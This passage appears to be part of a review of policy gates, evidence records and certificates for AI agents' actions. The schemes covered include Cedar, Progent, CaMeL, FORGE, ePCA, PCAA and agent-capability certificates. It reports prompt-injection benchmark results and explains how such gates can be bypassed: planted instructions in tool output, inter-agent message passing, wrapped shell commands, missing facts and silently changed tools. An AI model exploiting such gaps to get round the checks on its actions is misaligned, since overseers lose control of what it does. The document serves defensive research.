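Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so every evaluation ends. These restrictions also let engineers analyze a policy before anyone uses it. A compiler translates the policy into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none exist. To compare two versions of a policy, an engineer has the solver search for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If no such request exists, the versions are equivalent.

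In an example from AWS, this analysis catches a mistake. A shop grants bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then restricts the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive.

Supporters of policy checks apply formal proof to the rules and the engine instead of to each action. *Cedar* (2024) reports that Amazon's engineers used their Lean model of Cedar to prove important properties of its design. They do this work once, before deployment, and the agent takes no part in it.

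Cedar's rules cannot require one step to precede another, so AWS has added a second kind of rule that can. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it has looked up that account's balance within the past hour.

### Permissions for one task

A shop's general rules have to allow every refund the agent might legitimately make, so they are too broad for a single task. If a customer asks about order 7301, the agent has no reason to refund order 7302. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a narrow policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have tampered with. For this task, the policy might allow refunds on order 7301 only. The gate then checks each call without using a language model. It looks up the rules for the requested tool, tries those that forbid before those that allow, and applies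 the first rule whose conditions the arguments meet. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Agents often discover during a task that they need another tool, so the language model also revises the policy as results come in, and those results may contain malicious text. Shi and colleagues contain this risk by using an SMT solver to check whether a revision allows any new calls. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the gate adopts the revised policy P′ automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. For example, a revision that limits chat messages to one recipient takes effect at once, but one that adds an email tool needs approval.

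Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. But in these runs the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing and the improvement came from the rules the language model wrote. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the revisions needed approval.

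### Where a value came from

Suppose the order database says that a customer paid 80 euros, but the customer's email asks for 180 back. A rule that only limits the amount to 200 euros lets the agent refund 180. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes it possible to write rules about the origin of a value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, the plan. A second model reads untrusted text such as emails and extracts values from it, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy inspects these labels. The shop could require the amount to come from the order database, and the gate would then refuse the figure from the email. (The CaMeL literature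 calls the labels "capabilities", but they are not tokens that authorize an action.)

The gate often has to wait for these labels. Nikolaou and colleagues examined 28 of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo and could check 22 from the plan alone, before any tool had run. The other six depend on facts known only during execution, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

Nikolaou and colleagues also identify rules that cannot be enforced by checking each call separately. A company may require its security agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. An agent that opens a ticket and then stops has broken this rule without making a forbidden call. CaMeLoT therefore turns the whole plan into a finite-state model and checks every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven of the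 unsafe plans they constructed. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as they expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express. The agent has to supply a plan in a form that a program can analyse, but the gate still determines whether the plan follows the rules.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results for CaMeL. They split the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and ran five models on them. CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Most of this improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so their figures measure the effect of separating planning from untrusted data, not the effect of the policy checks.

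The separation reduces performance because the first model has to write its plan before it sees any results. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), larger commercial models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance.

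The attacks that still succeeded show that a guarantee for each agent does not extend to the team. When one agent passes text from a website to another, the second agent treats the message as instructions from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

### Rules about everything that led to an action

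*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records an agent's history without changing the agent's design. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, in which each event points to the later events it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file have influenced it, however many steps back. Another could require a supervisor's approval among the events that led to a refund.

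Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so a rule can mark an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, however many steps back the taint began. Evaluation still always ends when the set of facts is finite, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. When FORGE permits a refund under such a rule, its engine has derived "allow this refund" from recorded facts, one rule at a time. That derivation is a formal proof, and the gate found it without the agent's help.

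On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent for a GPT-4o agent that was also reminded of the user's request after each round of tool results. It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. On airline customer-service tasks that require the agent to follow the airline's rules, it raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. These figures do not show whether FORGE is better than Progent, because the test conditions must have differed. Both teams tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but without any defence Palumbo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 25.2 per cent, while Shi and colleagues measured 39.9 per cent.

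FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and a faithful record of events. If the graph lacks the link between a sensitive file and an email, the rule about leaks does not apply.

### A solver in place of the agent's proof

Executable Proof-Constrained Action (ePCA) sounds like a scheme in which the agent proves each action. In the design that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, however, the gate does the reasoning. People write axioms, conditions that must always hold, and the gate keeps track of a few facts about the current state. The agent expresses each action as a typed record, such as a transfer with an amount, and the gate rejects records that don't fit its fixed list of actions. A fixed translation then turns the record into a formula, and an SMT solver called Z3 tests whether the following can be true:

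s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ Φ

Here s describes the current state, ⟦j⟧ the effect of the action, and Φ the axioms. The gate allows the action if all three can be true together and blocks it if they contradict each other.

In their example of money transfers, the state consists of the total sent so far, the daily limit, and the agent's privilege level. One axiom is that the total can't exceed the limit. The other is that the limit can differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10. Suppose an agent with privilege level 1 has sent 400 and wants to send another 150. The transfer would raise the total to 550 and leave the limit at 500, which violates the first axiom, so the gate refuses it. The gate would allow a transfer of 80, because the total would then be 480.

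These axioms describe acceptable outcomes, as the clauses of the travel contract do. ePCA therefore shows that a gate can use such conditions without a proof from the agent, if a solver can decide the result.

The formula has a weakness that the transfer example doesn't show. It tests whether the action can be consistent with the axioms, but safety requires that the action cannot violate them. Suppose the bank charges a fee of between 0 and 10, and an agent that has sent 400 wants to send 95. With no fee, the total is 495 and every axiom holds, so the solver finds a consistent case and the transfer runs. But with a fee of 10, the total is 505, which exceeds the limit. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each action has exactly one outcome. Where outcomes are uncertain, the gate should have the solver search for a violation, s ∧ ⟦j⟧ ∧ ¬Φ, and run the action only if there is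 none. The obligation in a proof-carrying contract is equally strict, because it covers every state the tool may reach.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on proofs written by a model. Producing them takes extra computation, and a proof may not match what the system then executes, which could create a new vulnerability. Their gate therefore builds its formula from the action's parameters. The mismatch is a danger if the agent can choose which statement to prove. But Necula and Lee's kernel and the Airlock construct that statement themselves, so only the objection about computation applies to them.

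The evaluation's first scenario is the transfer task, with legitimate and forbidden sequences of actions from several language models. ePCA classified every case correctly for five of the models. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid executions. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, not counting the time the model needs to produce the typed record. The second scenario is a single twelve-round session in a simulated company network, where the model Kimi K2.5 was told to send internal data outside without approval. One axiom bars a session from the public internet once it has read confidential data. The agent read the data, could not get it out, and gave up.

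Two scenarios show that the mechanism works as designed, but they show very little about how well it would protect a real company. Wu and colleagues describe them as illustrations, not representative benchmarks. They chose the dangers and wrote the axioms, so it is unsurprising that the axioms covered those dangers. In the transfer task, they compared ePCA with a language model acting as a judge, whose accuracy ranged from 43.3 to 100 per cent, and with a rule checker without memory, which was right in half the cases for four of the five models. Such a checker cannot enforce a limit on a daily total, so this comparison mainly shows the value of memory. FORGE's rules, or a simple counter, might have done equally well. The scenarios also don't test how often the translation fails for actions less structured than a transfer, which Wu and colleagues regard as a central open problem.

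### When the two gates give the same verdict

A gate can enforce a rule correctly and still permit harm. Wu and colleagues concede that their solver rules out violations of the listed axioms, but not unsafe actions in general. Progent does not help if somebody tricks a shopping agent into preferring one legitimate product over another, because the agent may buy either. Even a simple rule can differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but tests whether the amount is below 500, so the gate refuses a refund of exactly $500. Ciliberto and colleagues prefer conditions on outcomes to permission rules because it is difficult to foresee every harmful case. Carrying proofs would not solve this problem, since a proof from a bad rule permits the same harm as evaluating that rule directly.

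The gate may also lack facts that another organization holds. Suppose the shop refunds only goods that the carrier has taken back. The gate can ask the carrier, or the agent can bring a signed statement. Carrying the statement makes sense, but the agent doesn't need to add a proof, because the gate can verify the signature and then apply its own rules to the return. The agent does need one if the gate has no procedure for combining the statements it receives, for instance because the carrier has delegated confirming returns to a depot under a scheme the shop has never seen. Appel and Felten designed their logic for cases like this.

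Missing facts are most dangerous in rules that forbid. Datalog treats every fact it cannot derive as false, so a rule that blocks refunds to cards reported stolen has no effect if the bank's report hasn't reached the gate. It is safer to require the bank's confirmation that the card is good, because a missing message then leads to a refusal. In Cedar, the gate ignores any rule whose evaluation ends in an error, so a forbid rule that fails this way doesn't block the action. AWS prevents many such errors by validating rules against the tools' descriptions beforehand.

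Finally, a gate cannot decide some conditions on the spot, such as whether a script always finishes, and its solver may run out of time on others. Wu and colleagues' proof that ePCA is safe covers only cases where the solver returns yes or no. If the solver returns neither, a safe gate has to refuse the action, and the agent could then get a permitted action approved by supplying a proof.

Both gates can apply the same policy Π to the same facts F. A policy check allows action a if its procedure finds that "allow a" follows from Π and F. A gate that requires a carried proof allows a if the agent supplies a valid proof of the same thing. They give the same verdict on every request if four conditions hold:

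- Both gates use the same policy and apply it to exactly the call that will run.
- Both have the same facts at the moment of decision, and treat missing facts alike.
- The policy check always reaches the right answer in time.
- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the agent finds and sends a proof in time whenever one exists.

A carried proof can get a permitted action approved when the gate's own policy check would run out of time and refuse it. But requiring a proof can also block an action that the policy check would allow, because the agent may fail to find the proof. For the refund, the travel bookings and the transfer limit, a gate with the right facts can always compute the answer. In those cases, if the proof checker is sound, requiring a proof can change the verdict only by blocking a permitted action.

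## The case for an evidence record: Proof-Carrying Agent Actions (PCAA)

A carried proof and a policy check can each settle whether the shop's agent may refund 180 euros on order 7301. If the customer disputes the amount three months later, the finance department will want to know who asked for the refund, which version of the policy applied, whether a supervisor agreed and how much money went out. The verdict alone contains none of this. Wang designed PCAA to answer such questions. Its gate decides by an ordinary policy check, and the agent supplies no proof. For each high-risk action, the system opens an evidence record before the action runs and closes it once the outcome is known.

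### One publication, three logs

Large companies often run agents in several runtimes (a runtime is the software that carries out an agent's calls). When an agent publishes a price list on a public website, the log entry depends on the runtime. A local coding tool logs a shell command that uploads a file. An agent built with a programming framework logs a tool call with a file name and an address. A vendor-hosted platform may record only a change in session state. Each vendor chooses its own log format and which details to keep. An investigator must first recognize that the three entries describe the same kind of act, and may then find an approval in only one of them.

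No vendor can fix this alone, because each sees only its own runtime. Wang therefore wants the company that deploys the agents to keep its own record, with the same structure for every runtime. Other products can still block actions close to where they happen. For example, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can apply a policy just before a tool runs. PCAA stores the toolkit's receipts in the company's record, but they cannot close the record or change who makes the final decision about the action.

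### What the certificate contains

PCAA's certificate, the evidence record for an action a, has five parts:

C(a) = (E, Qᵣ, Qₕ, P, I)

- **E** is the action envelope, which describes the action: its goal, the agent, the runtime, the systems it may touch, the workflow it belongs to and the people responsible.
- **Qᵣ** holds the runtime's receipts. PCAA expects them at up to four stages: before the model receives its input, before a tool runs, after it has run, and before the agent delivers its output.
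- **Qₕ** holds the receipts for human approvals, each with the approver, the decision, the time and the workflow.
- **P** is the proof bundle, which the system exports for later readers. It contains a readable summary, the evidence, the results of some checks and a manifest. The manifest includes a hash of the other contents, written in a fixed order so that the same contents always give the same hash.
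- **I** is the integrity material, such as signatures or attestations, which makes later changes to the record detectable.

Despite its name, P is not a formal proof. The integrity material can be as simple as a hash. Wang allows credentials that other organizations can read and, later, cryptographic proofs of the computation, but requires neither. A blockchain entry can support a certificate but cannot replace one.

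The most distinctive part of the envelope is its chain of accountability, which names the requester, the policy owner, the runtime owner, the final authority and any approvers. For the refund, these might be the support team, the finance department, the IT department, the head of customer service and a supervisor. Ordinary logs often record what an agent did but not whose rule allowed it.

### The refund at five checkpoints

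Suppose version 12 of the shop's refund policy lets the support agent refund up to 200 euros but requires a supervisor's approval above 100. The refund passes five checkpoints, each a function that the shop's software calls.

| Checkpoint | Function | What the system writes for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action admissibility | guard | The decision: approval required, because 180 is above 100 |
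| Action open | createAction | An identifier and the envelope: 180 euros, order 7301, policy version 12, the people responsible |
| Assumption capture | recordAssumption | What the agent relied on: the order is 30 days old, and the carrier has collected the goods |
| Approval | waitForApproval | The supervisor's name and decision, with the time |
| Outcome closure | updateOutcome | The payment service's receipt for 180 euros and the final status |

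The guard can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, send it for approval or require a simulation first. A simulation is a trial run without effects, such as counting the rows that a database command would delete. The guard chooses before createAction opens the record, so the certificate doesn't affect the choice. The supervisor's approval is the only item recorded afterwards that can hold back the refund.

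Recording an assumption does not test it. If the carrier never collected the goods, the refund still goes out, and the certificate records the false statement on which the refund was based. Finance can then see that the return data were wrong and that the supervisor approved a refund that looked legitimate. Wang argues that without a record of what the decision relied on, a later replay would show only a history of statuses.

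Existing agent tools tend to lack this checkpoint. In a commentary on PCAA, Daniel Vaughan (2026) compared the five checkpoints with the controls of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Codex CLI can run a company's own scripts before and after each tool call and can pause for approval, which covers much of what PCAA requires. But it does not save what the agent relied on when an action went through. A script that runs after the call can store a snapshot of files and settings, but the files may have changed since the decision was made.

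### Where an action goes, and who could have stopped it

A command that uploads a file looks much the same whether the file goes to the company's test server or to an employee's personal cloud storage. PCAA therefore records facts about the boundary that an action crosses:

- the destination's type, address, owner and visibility
- whether the account is the company's, a personal one or unknown
- which client program the agent used
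- whether the action writes outside the company or involves sensitive data
- whether anybody can reverse it

The guard can use these facts in its rules. A company might require approval for every upload from a personal or unknown account, no matter which command performs it. For the refund, the record would show that the money left the shop's own merchant account and that the shop cannot easily get it back.

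PCAA relies on the facts it is given, so it has the same weakness as the rule about the order's age, where the language model wrote the date. An agent that reports its own account as "company" can be wrong or can have followed a malicious instruction, so the entry is only as reliable as the component that observed the account.

The record also states how much force an approval had. Two refunds may both carry the note "approved by supervisor", although in one case the payment waited for the supervisor's click and in the other it had gone out three minutes earlier. PCAA distinguishes four classes of approval enforceability:

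- **Pre-execution gate:** the action cannot run until the approver agrees.
- **Delegated runtime control:** the company leaves it to the runtime to pause selected actions and wait.
- **Runtime-controlled:** the runtime's own settings determine whether anything waits.
- **Observe only:** nothing waits, and the system collects evidence afterwards.

An auditor who samples approved refunds can set aside those in the last class, because the supervisor could not have prevented them. Many logs record only whether an action was reviewed. Adding the class is simple, and an ordinary policy engine could log it just as well.

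### Actions that never ran

If the agent asks for 250 euros, the guard blocks the request before it reaches the payment service, so a log of executed actions would not include it. PCAA records the blocked request in a "non-execution proof" and has separate labels for actions that ran, partly ran or are still waiting. A reviewer can then see, for example, that an agent tried the same forbidden refund eleven times after reading a certain email, which may matter more than any refund it made.

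The label overstates what the record shows, which is only that the guard did not release this request. The customer could still have received the 250 euros by another route unless every payment had to pass through the guard (complete mediation), and no record can ensure that. Wang (2026) presents *ZeroGate*, a later design in which an approver signs an exact action in advance, and concedes that a record from a component that only observes cannot establish that anything prevented a denied action. Wang also warns that a system can record that it released an action and then crash before sending it, so the permission to pay and the payment need separate evidence.

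### Counting the receipts

Runtimes differ in how much they report. Let R_exp be the stages at which the system expects a receipt for action a, and R_obs the stages at which one arrived. Receipt completeness is the share of expected stages that are covered:

ρ(a) = |R_exp ∩ R_obs| / |R_exp|

If the shop expects receipts at all four stages and the runtime reports only before and after the tool call, the refund scores 2/4 = 0.5. If the system expects no receipts, the score is 1 if any arrive and 0 if none do. An average over many actions therefore mixes runtimes that failed to report with runtimes that weren't expected to.

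The score stops a company from presenting an incomplete record as complete, but it does not measure whether a receipt is true or important. A missing receipt from after the tool call, which could show whether the payment went out, lowers the score as much as a missing receipt from before the model's input.

### Replaying the decision

To replay the refund decision, PCAA recomputes the envelope, the risk result, the snapshot of the policy and the contents covered by the manifest, and compares them with what it stored. It looks for four kinds of failure:

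- **Missing evidence:** the supervisor's receipt is no longer there.
- **Manifest mismatch:** somebody has changed 180 euros to 80 in the stored record, so the hash no longer fits.
- **Policy drift:** the policy snapshot no longer matches, for instance because somebody overwrote the approval threshold of 100 euros with 200.
- **Risk drift:** the same refund now receives a materially different risk result, perhaps because a programmer has changed the scoring.

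This is more useful than reading an old log, because the auditor learns whether the stored inputs still lead to the stored decision. But the manifest check won't catch an insider who can rewrite both the record and its hash. Wang makes the same point about the data published with *ZeroGate*, where checksums stored beside the data reveal inconsistencies but not the replacement of both together. Detecting such a replacement requires someone else to hold a copy of the hash or sign it.

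Replay also repeats mistakes. Suppose the policy limits refunds to 200 euros, but a programming error makes the guard apply a limit of 300. The guard will allow a refund of 250 euros and allow it again on replay, so the two results will agree. A formal proof would have exposed this error, because no valid derivation leads from a limit of 200 to a refund of 250, whatever the guard computes. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish Wang's use of "proof", which refers to structured evidence that supports accountability, from a checked derivation of an obligation that covers a tool's possible outcomes. Wang accepts the distinction in *ZeroGate*, where an approver's signature authenticates the approver's statement but is not a machine-checked derivation that the policy allows the action.

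### Ninety-six traces

To evaluate PCAA, Wang replayed 24 scenario templates, called seeds, on each of four families of runtime: a programming framework, a gateway for API requests, a managed agent platform, and runtimes that only observe actions or import records of them. This produced 96 traces. The correct decision was to allow the action in 24 traces, simulate it first in 20, require approval in 28 and block it in 24. Wang also tested two simpler methods for comparison, a set of static rules and a scalar heuristic, which gives each action a single score and compares that score with thresholds.

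| Method | Exact accuracy | Severe recall | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Scalar heuristic | 0.375 | 0.778 | 0.182 |
| PCAA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Exact accuracy is the share of traces that received the correct decision. PCAA was right in all 96, the static rules in 56 and the heuristic in 36. Severe recall is the share of severe cases that a method caught. PCAA and the static rules both caught all of them, so on this benchmark PCAA was no better than static rules at stopping the worst actions. They differed in false alarms, as only four in ten of the static rules' blocks were correct. The other six stopped actions that should have been allowed, simulated or approved.

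However, the accuracy comes from the guard's policy check, not from the certificate. The evaluation compares this detailed check with two cruder ones, and static rules that used the same boundary facts might have done as well. Outside researchers can't test this because Wang withholds the scenarios, the policy thresholds and the heuristic's weights.

The paper also reports that PCAA sent 28 of the 96 traces to review (29.2 per cent) and 20 to simulation (20.8 per cent), and blocked 24 (25.0 per cent). It presents this as a sign that PCAA uses reviewers' attention sensibly. But because PCAA got every trace right, these figures just match the mix of cases in the benchmark, so a company's own reviewers might face far more work or far less.

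Average receipt completeness was 0.516, which Wang attributes to the deliberate mix of runtimes, some of which report very little. The number depends on which runtimes a company combines, so Vaughan's conclusion that companies should expect to lose about half of their evidence when they combine runtimes may not hold for other mixes. More tellingly, PCAA rated every trace ready for replay although about half of the receipts were missing by its own measure. One of its checks on a finished record requires only that the system has computed the receipt coverage, so a record with no receipts can pass it. "Ready for replay" therefore means that PCAA can recompute its own decision, not that the runtime confirmed what happened.

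The checkpoints took 0.35 milliseconds on average, and 99 per cent of measurements were at or below 0.72 milliseconds. These times cannot include a supervisor's response time, and they probably exclude network calls too. When Wang ran ZeroGate in Microsoft's cloud, requesting an approval from a separate service and recording it durably took 25 milliseconds or less in 95 per cent of cases with one worker, and 334 milliseconds or less with 32 workers. ZeroGate works differently from PCAA, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a company that runs its approval service on another machine should expect delays closer to ZeroGate's.

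### Taking parts away

Wang regards the ablations, in which the system runs with one component removed, as stronger evidence than the perfect score.

| Version | Exact accuracy | Share sent to review | Manifest stability | Proof closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PCAA | 1.000 | 0.292 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| No boundary facts | 0.875 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| No approval enforceability | 0.917 | 0.375 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
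| No integrity part | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.000 | 0.708 |

Without the boundary facts, PCAA got 12 traces wrong and sent 12 fewer to review, probably because it no longer detected 12 actions whose destinations made them risky. Without approval enforceability, it got eight wrong and sent eight more to review, apparently for actions that needed no approval. (Both numbers are multiples of four, which suggests that a seed came out the same way in all four runtimes and that the benchmark has closer to 24 independent cases than 96.) Both kinds of information improved PCAA's decisions, and they would presumably improve those of any gate, whether or not it keeps certificates.

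Removing the integrity part did not change any decisions. Manifest stability fell from 1 to 0, but this mostly confirms that the part was gone, since it is what produces a stable manifest. Proof closure, the share of actions whose record reaches a complete final state, fell to 0.708, or 68 of 96 traces. The number of remaining traces, 28, equals the number that required approval, but the paper does not specify whether they are the same traces. The ablation involved no tampering, so it does not measure how often the integrity part catches a forged or damaged record.

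Vaughan counts assumption capture as part of the integrity component and concludes that the ablation demonstrates the value of assumption capture. But in PCAA, assumption capture is a separate checkpoint, and no ablation removed it. No ablation replaced the whole certificate with an ordinary log and had investigators work with both, either. That experiment would most directly test whether PCAA lets people establish afterwards who allowed an action and why, which is its purpose.

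### Who built the benchmark

Wang is affiliated with Ond Holdings, and the scenarios, the correct answers and the system under test all come from the same source. The implementation is part of OSuite, a commercial platform advertised on Product Hunt's *OSuite* page as a "governance control plane for AI agent fleets". A perfect score under these conditions shows that the program does what its designer intended, but it is weak evidence of how the program handles actions the designer did not think of.

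Wang acknowledges much of this openly, describing the paper as a systems proposal with limited public validation and stating that a perfect score on a protected benchmark does not mean that anyone has solved runtime governance. Wang also treats some of the results as a historical baseline that later versions of the system may not reproduce. Wang withholds the scenarios on the grounds that they would show readers how to build the system, and says that the metric definitions, totals and ablations still let readers judge the method. A vendor may reasonably protect its product this way, but readers then have to take the central result on trust.

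PCAA's remaining claim is architectural. Tracing, approval workflows, rule engines and signatures already existed, and PCAA attaches their results to a single record that runs from decision to outcome. Wang expects PCAA to be less useful where a runtime cannot supply meaningful receipts or hold an action until somebody approves it.

### What the later papers add

A certificate is useful only if the approved action and the executed action are the same. A supervisor may approve "refund for order 7301" while the call that runs pays 280 euros. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) addresses this with a layer underneath PCAA. The layer translates each call into a standard description, with fields such as the operation, the target and the systems affected, and hashes the description to produce a fingerprint. An approval then applies to the fingerprint, not the text the supervisor saw. If the amount is one of the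 described fields, the call for 280 euros has a different fingerprint from the approved one and needs a new approval.

The translation has to identify what a command does, however it is written. A programmer can publish code with the command "git push origin main" or wrap the same command inside another shell, where a rule that checks the first word misses it. A rule that looks for dangerous phrases may also block a search for "kubectl delete namespace prod" in a manual, although the search deletes nothing. *CAVA* tests such cases with 96 seeds in 384 variants and reports a score of 1.000 on all nine measures. The two baselines, a rule on the literal text and a rule on the first words, score 0.000 on most of them. Some of those zeros are unavoidable, since a text rule issues no receipts and so cannot score on whether they are reproducible. Wang keeps the production version of the translator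 private, partly to preserve a reason to buy the managed product, and writes that CAVA will become more credible once its creator is no longer the only author of its test cases.

*CAVA* also reports full success at matching actions across runtimes, the problem PCAA began with. *ZeroGate*, from September 2026, makes a more cautious claim. The standard description includes the runtime's name, so the same action can have different fingerprints in two runtimes, and Wang states that the experiment does not establish a shared identity. A supervisor who has approved a publication by shell command must approve it again if the agent switches to a tool call. This is safe, and the two records still have the same structure, but an investigator cannot find every instance of an action by searching for a single fingerprint.

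One experiment in *ZeroGate* tests what a gate has to check when a request carries an approval. Wang constructed 1,460 requests for payments, emails, deployments and file storage, 1,360 of which should be blocked. These included altered actions, approvals based on an outdated policy and reused single-use approvals. ZeroGate's checking program blocked all 1,360, as did a separately written policy check that tested the same conditions, including whether the request matched the approved action. When Wang removed that comparison, the policy check wrongly allowed 140 requests, and when it no longer tested whether the facts behind the approval were current, it wrongly allowed 240. Because both complete programs compared each request with an approval, the experiment does not show how well a gate would work without an approval to compare against.

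Wang again supplied both the requests and the expected answers, and the approvals came from a simple test program instead of PCAA's full review process. No outside group has published a test of PCAA itself, and Vaughan repeats its figures without rerunning anything. But *ZeroGate* includes its code and raw records, so other researchers can repeat this experiment, unlike the one with PCAA's 96 traces.

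## How other certificate schemes compare with PCAA

PCAA keeps one record of a refund, from the decision to the payment. Seven other schemes each cover a narrower part of that history. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate for an agent's tools that exists before the agent acts. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) create authority for a single action. In *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages; Ghosh, 2026), agents attach evidence to the messages they send each other. The zero-knowledge proof of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández shows that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the data behind it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang) certifies a run after it has finished. For legal work, *Certificate of Action* proposes a signed record of the grounds for an agent's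 decision.

| Scheme | What it attests | Who issues it | When it exists | Can it stop the action? | What users must trust | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAA (Wang) | Decision, approval and outcome of one action | The company's governance software | Opened before, closed after | The guard and the approver can, the certificate cannot | The guard, the runtimes' reports, the stored hashes | 96 unpublished traces |
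| Capability-bound certificate (Zhou) | The agent's model, tools and limits | An authority, organization, person or parent agent | Before, for many actions | Yes, if the tools have changed | The issuers and the list of current tools | 7 attacks on teams of 5 to 20 agents |
| Proof-derived authorization (He and Yu) | Grounds and limits for one action | A broker, after several evaluators approve | Before | Yes, by withholding the credential | Evaluators, broker, evidence store, input data | 10,000 synthetic requests |
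| EBL-Core (Wu and colleagues) | That one exact action met two policies | A grant issuer | Before, for one use | Yes, if the service demands a grant | Decision program, grant store, service | 49 checks, 200 concurrency trials |
| PCM (Ghosh) | Past events and a person's approval | A signer that the agent cannot control | Before the receiver acts | Yes, if the receiver obeys the verdict | The signer and those who report to it | 926 messages, 712 of them lies |
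| Zero-knowledge authorization (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | That a hidden request satisfies a policy | The agent | Before | Yes, if the gate demands it | Proof setup, encoded policy, source of the private data | 20 timed runs of one configuration |
| Execution Attestation Certificate (*Proof of Execution*) | That a finished run stayed within its limits | The gateway, after validation | After | Only later actions | Gateway, recorder, holder of the write credentials | Injected attacks, 10,000 trials each |
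| *Certificate of Action* | Reasoning, policy and authority behind a decision | A signer with a certified key | At the moment of execution | Not by itself | Signer, certificate and timestamp authorities | A proposal without headline results |

### Certifying the agent's tools

Suppose the shop has certified its support agent with two tools, order lookup and refunds. A week later someone installs a plug-in that adds a web browser. The agent can now read malicious websites and send customer data to them, but an ordinary login check doesn't detect the change because the agent still logs in with the same key. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation.

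Zhou's remedy extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use to prove their identity. The extra field holds a hash of the agent's complete tool list, with each tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its code. When the agent asks for a credential, such as the key to the payment service, a verifier makes four checks:

1. The signatures lead from the agent's certificate back to a trusted root, and no certificate on the way grants more than the one above it.
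2. The hash of the agent's current tools equals the hash in the certificate.
3. The certificate's limits allow this credential.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

The browser makes the second check fail. The agent then cannot access the payment service until a person or organization authorizes the new set of tools. Updating the refund tool has the same effect because it changes the hash of the tool's code.

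For a closed-source tool, however, the hash covers only the public description, so the vendor can change what the tool does without invalidating the certificate. The verifier also needs an accurate list of current tools from a source other than the agent, because a compromised agent could leave out the browser. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, a draft for an internet standard, similarly puts an agent's capabilities and delegation limits into an X.509 certificate.

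A malicious email that tricks the agent into requesting an undeserved refund changes none of the agent's tools, so the certificate stays valid. For such cases, Zhou adds a log of interactions and a way to check that the declared model produced an output, in which a verifier reruns the model on the recorded input and compares the results. A substitute model whose outputs differed on a share ε of calls would pass n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 clean checks, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent. This works only for models that give nearly the same output each time, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in reproducibility among nine models. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared model produced the refund request, so the check can't establish whether the refund was deserved.

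In Zhou's tests on teams of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected all seven attacks as they happened, without false alarms. It did not stop three attacks that manipulate an agent through the text it reads, but investigators could trace them in the log afterwards.

### Authority for one refund

A certified agent may still hold a standing permission to refund any order. Under He and Yu's scheme, the agent has no such permission and can only propose an action, such as refunding 180 euros on order 7301. Software outside the agent then assembles what they call a Justification Proof. It contains the proposed action, the relevant facts, the policy and its version, a risk rating, and a boundary, which is the most that any resulting credential may allow. Despite its name, it is an evidence record rather than a formal proof, because no checker derives the permission from the policy.

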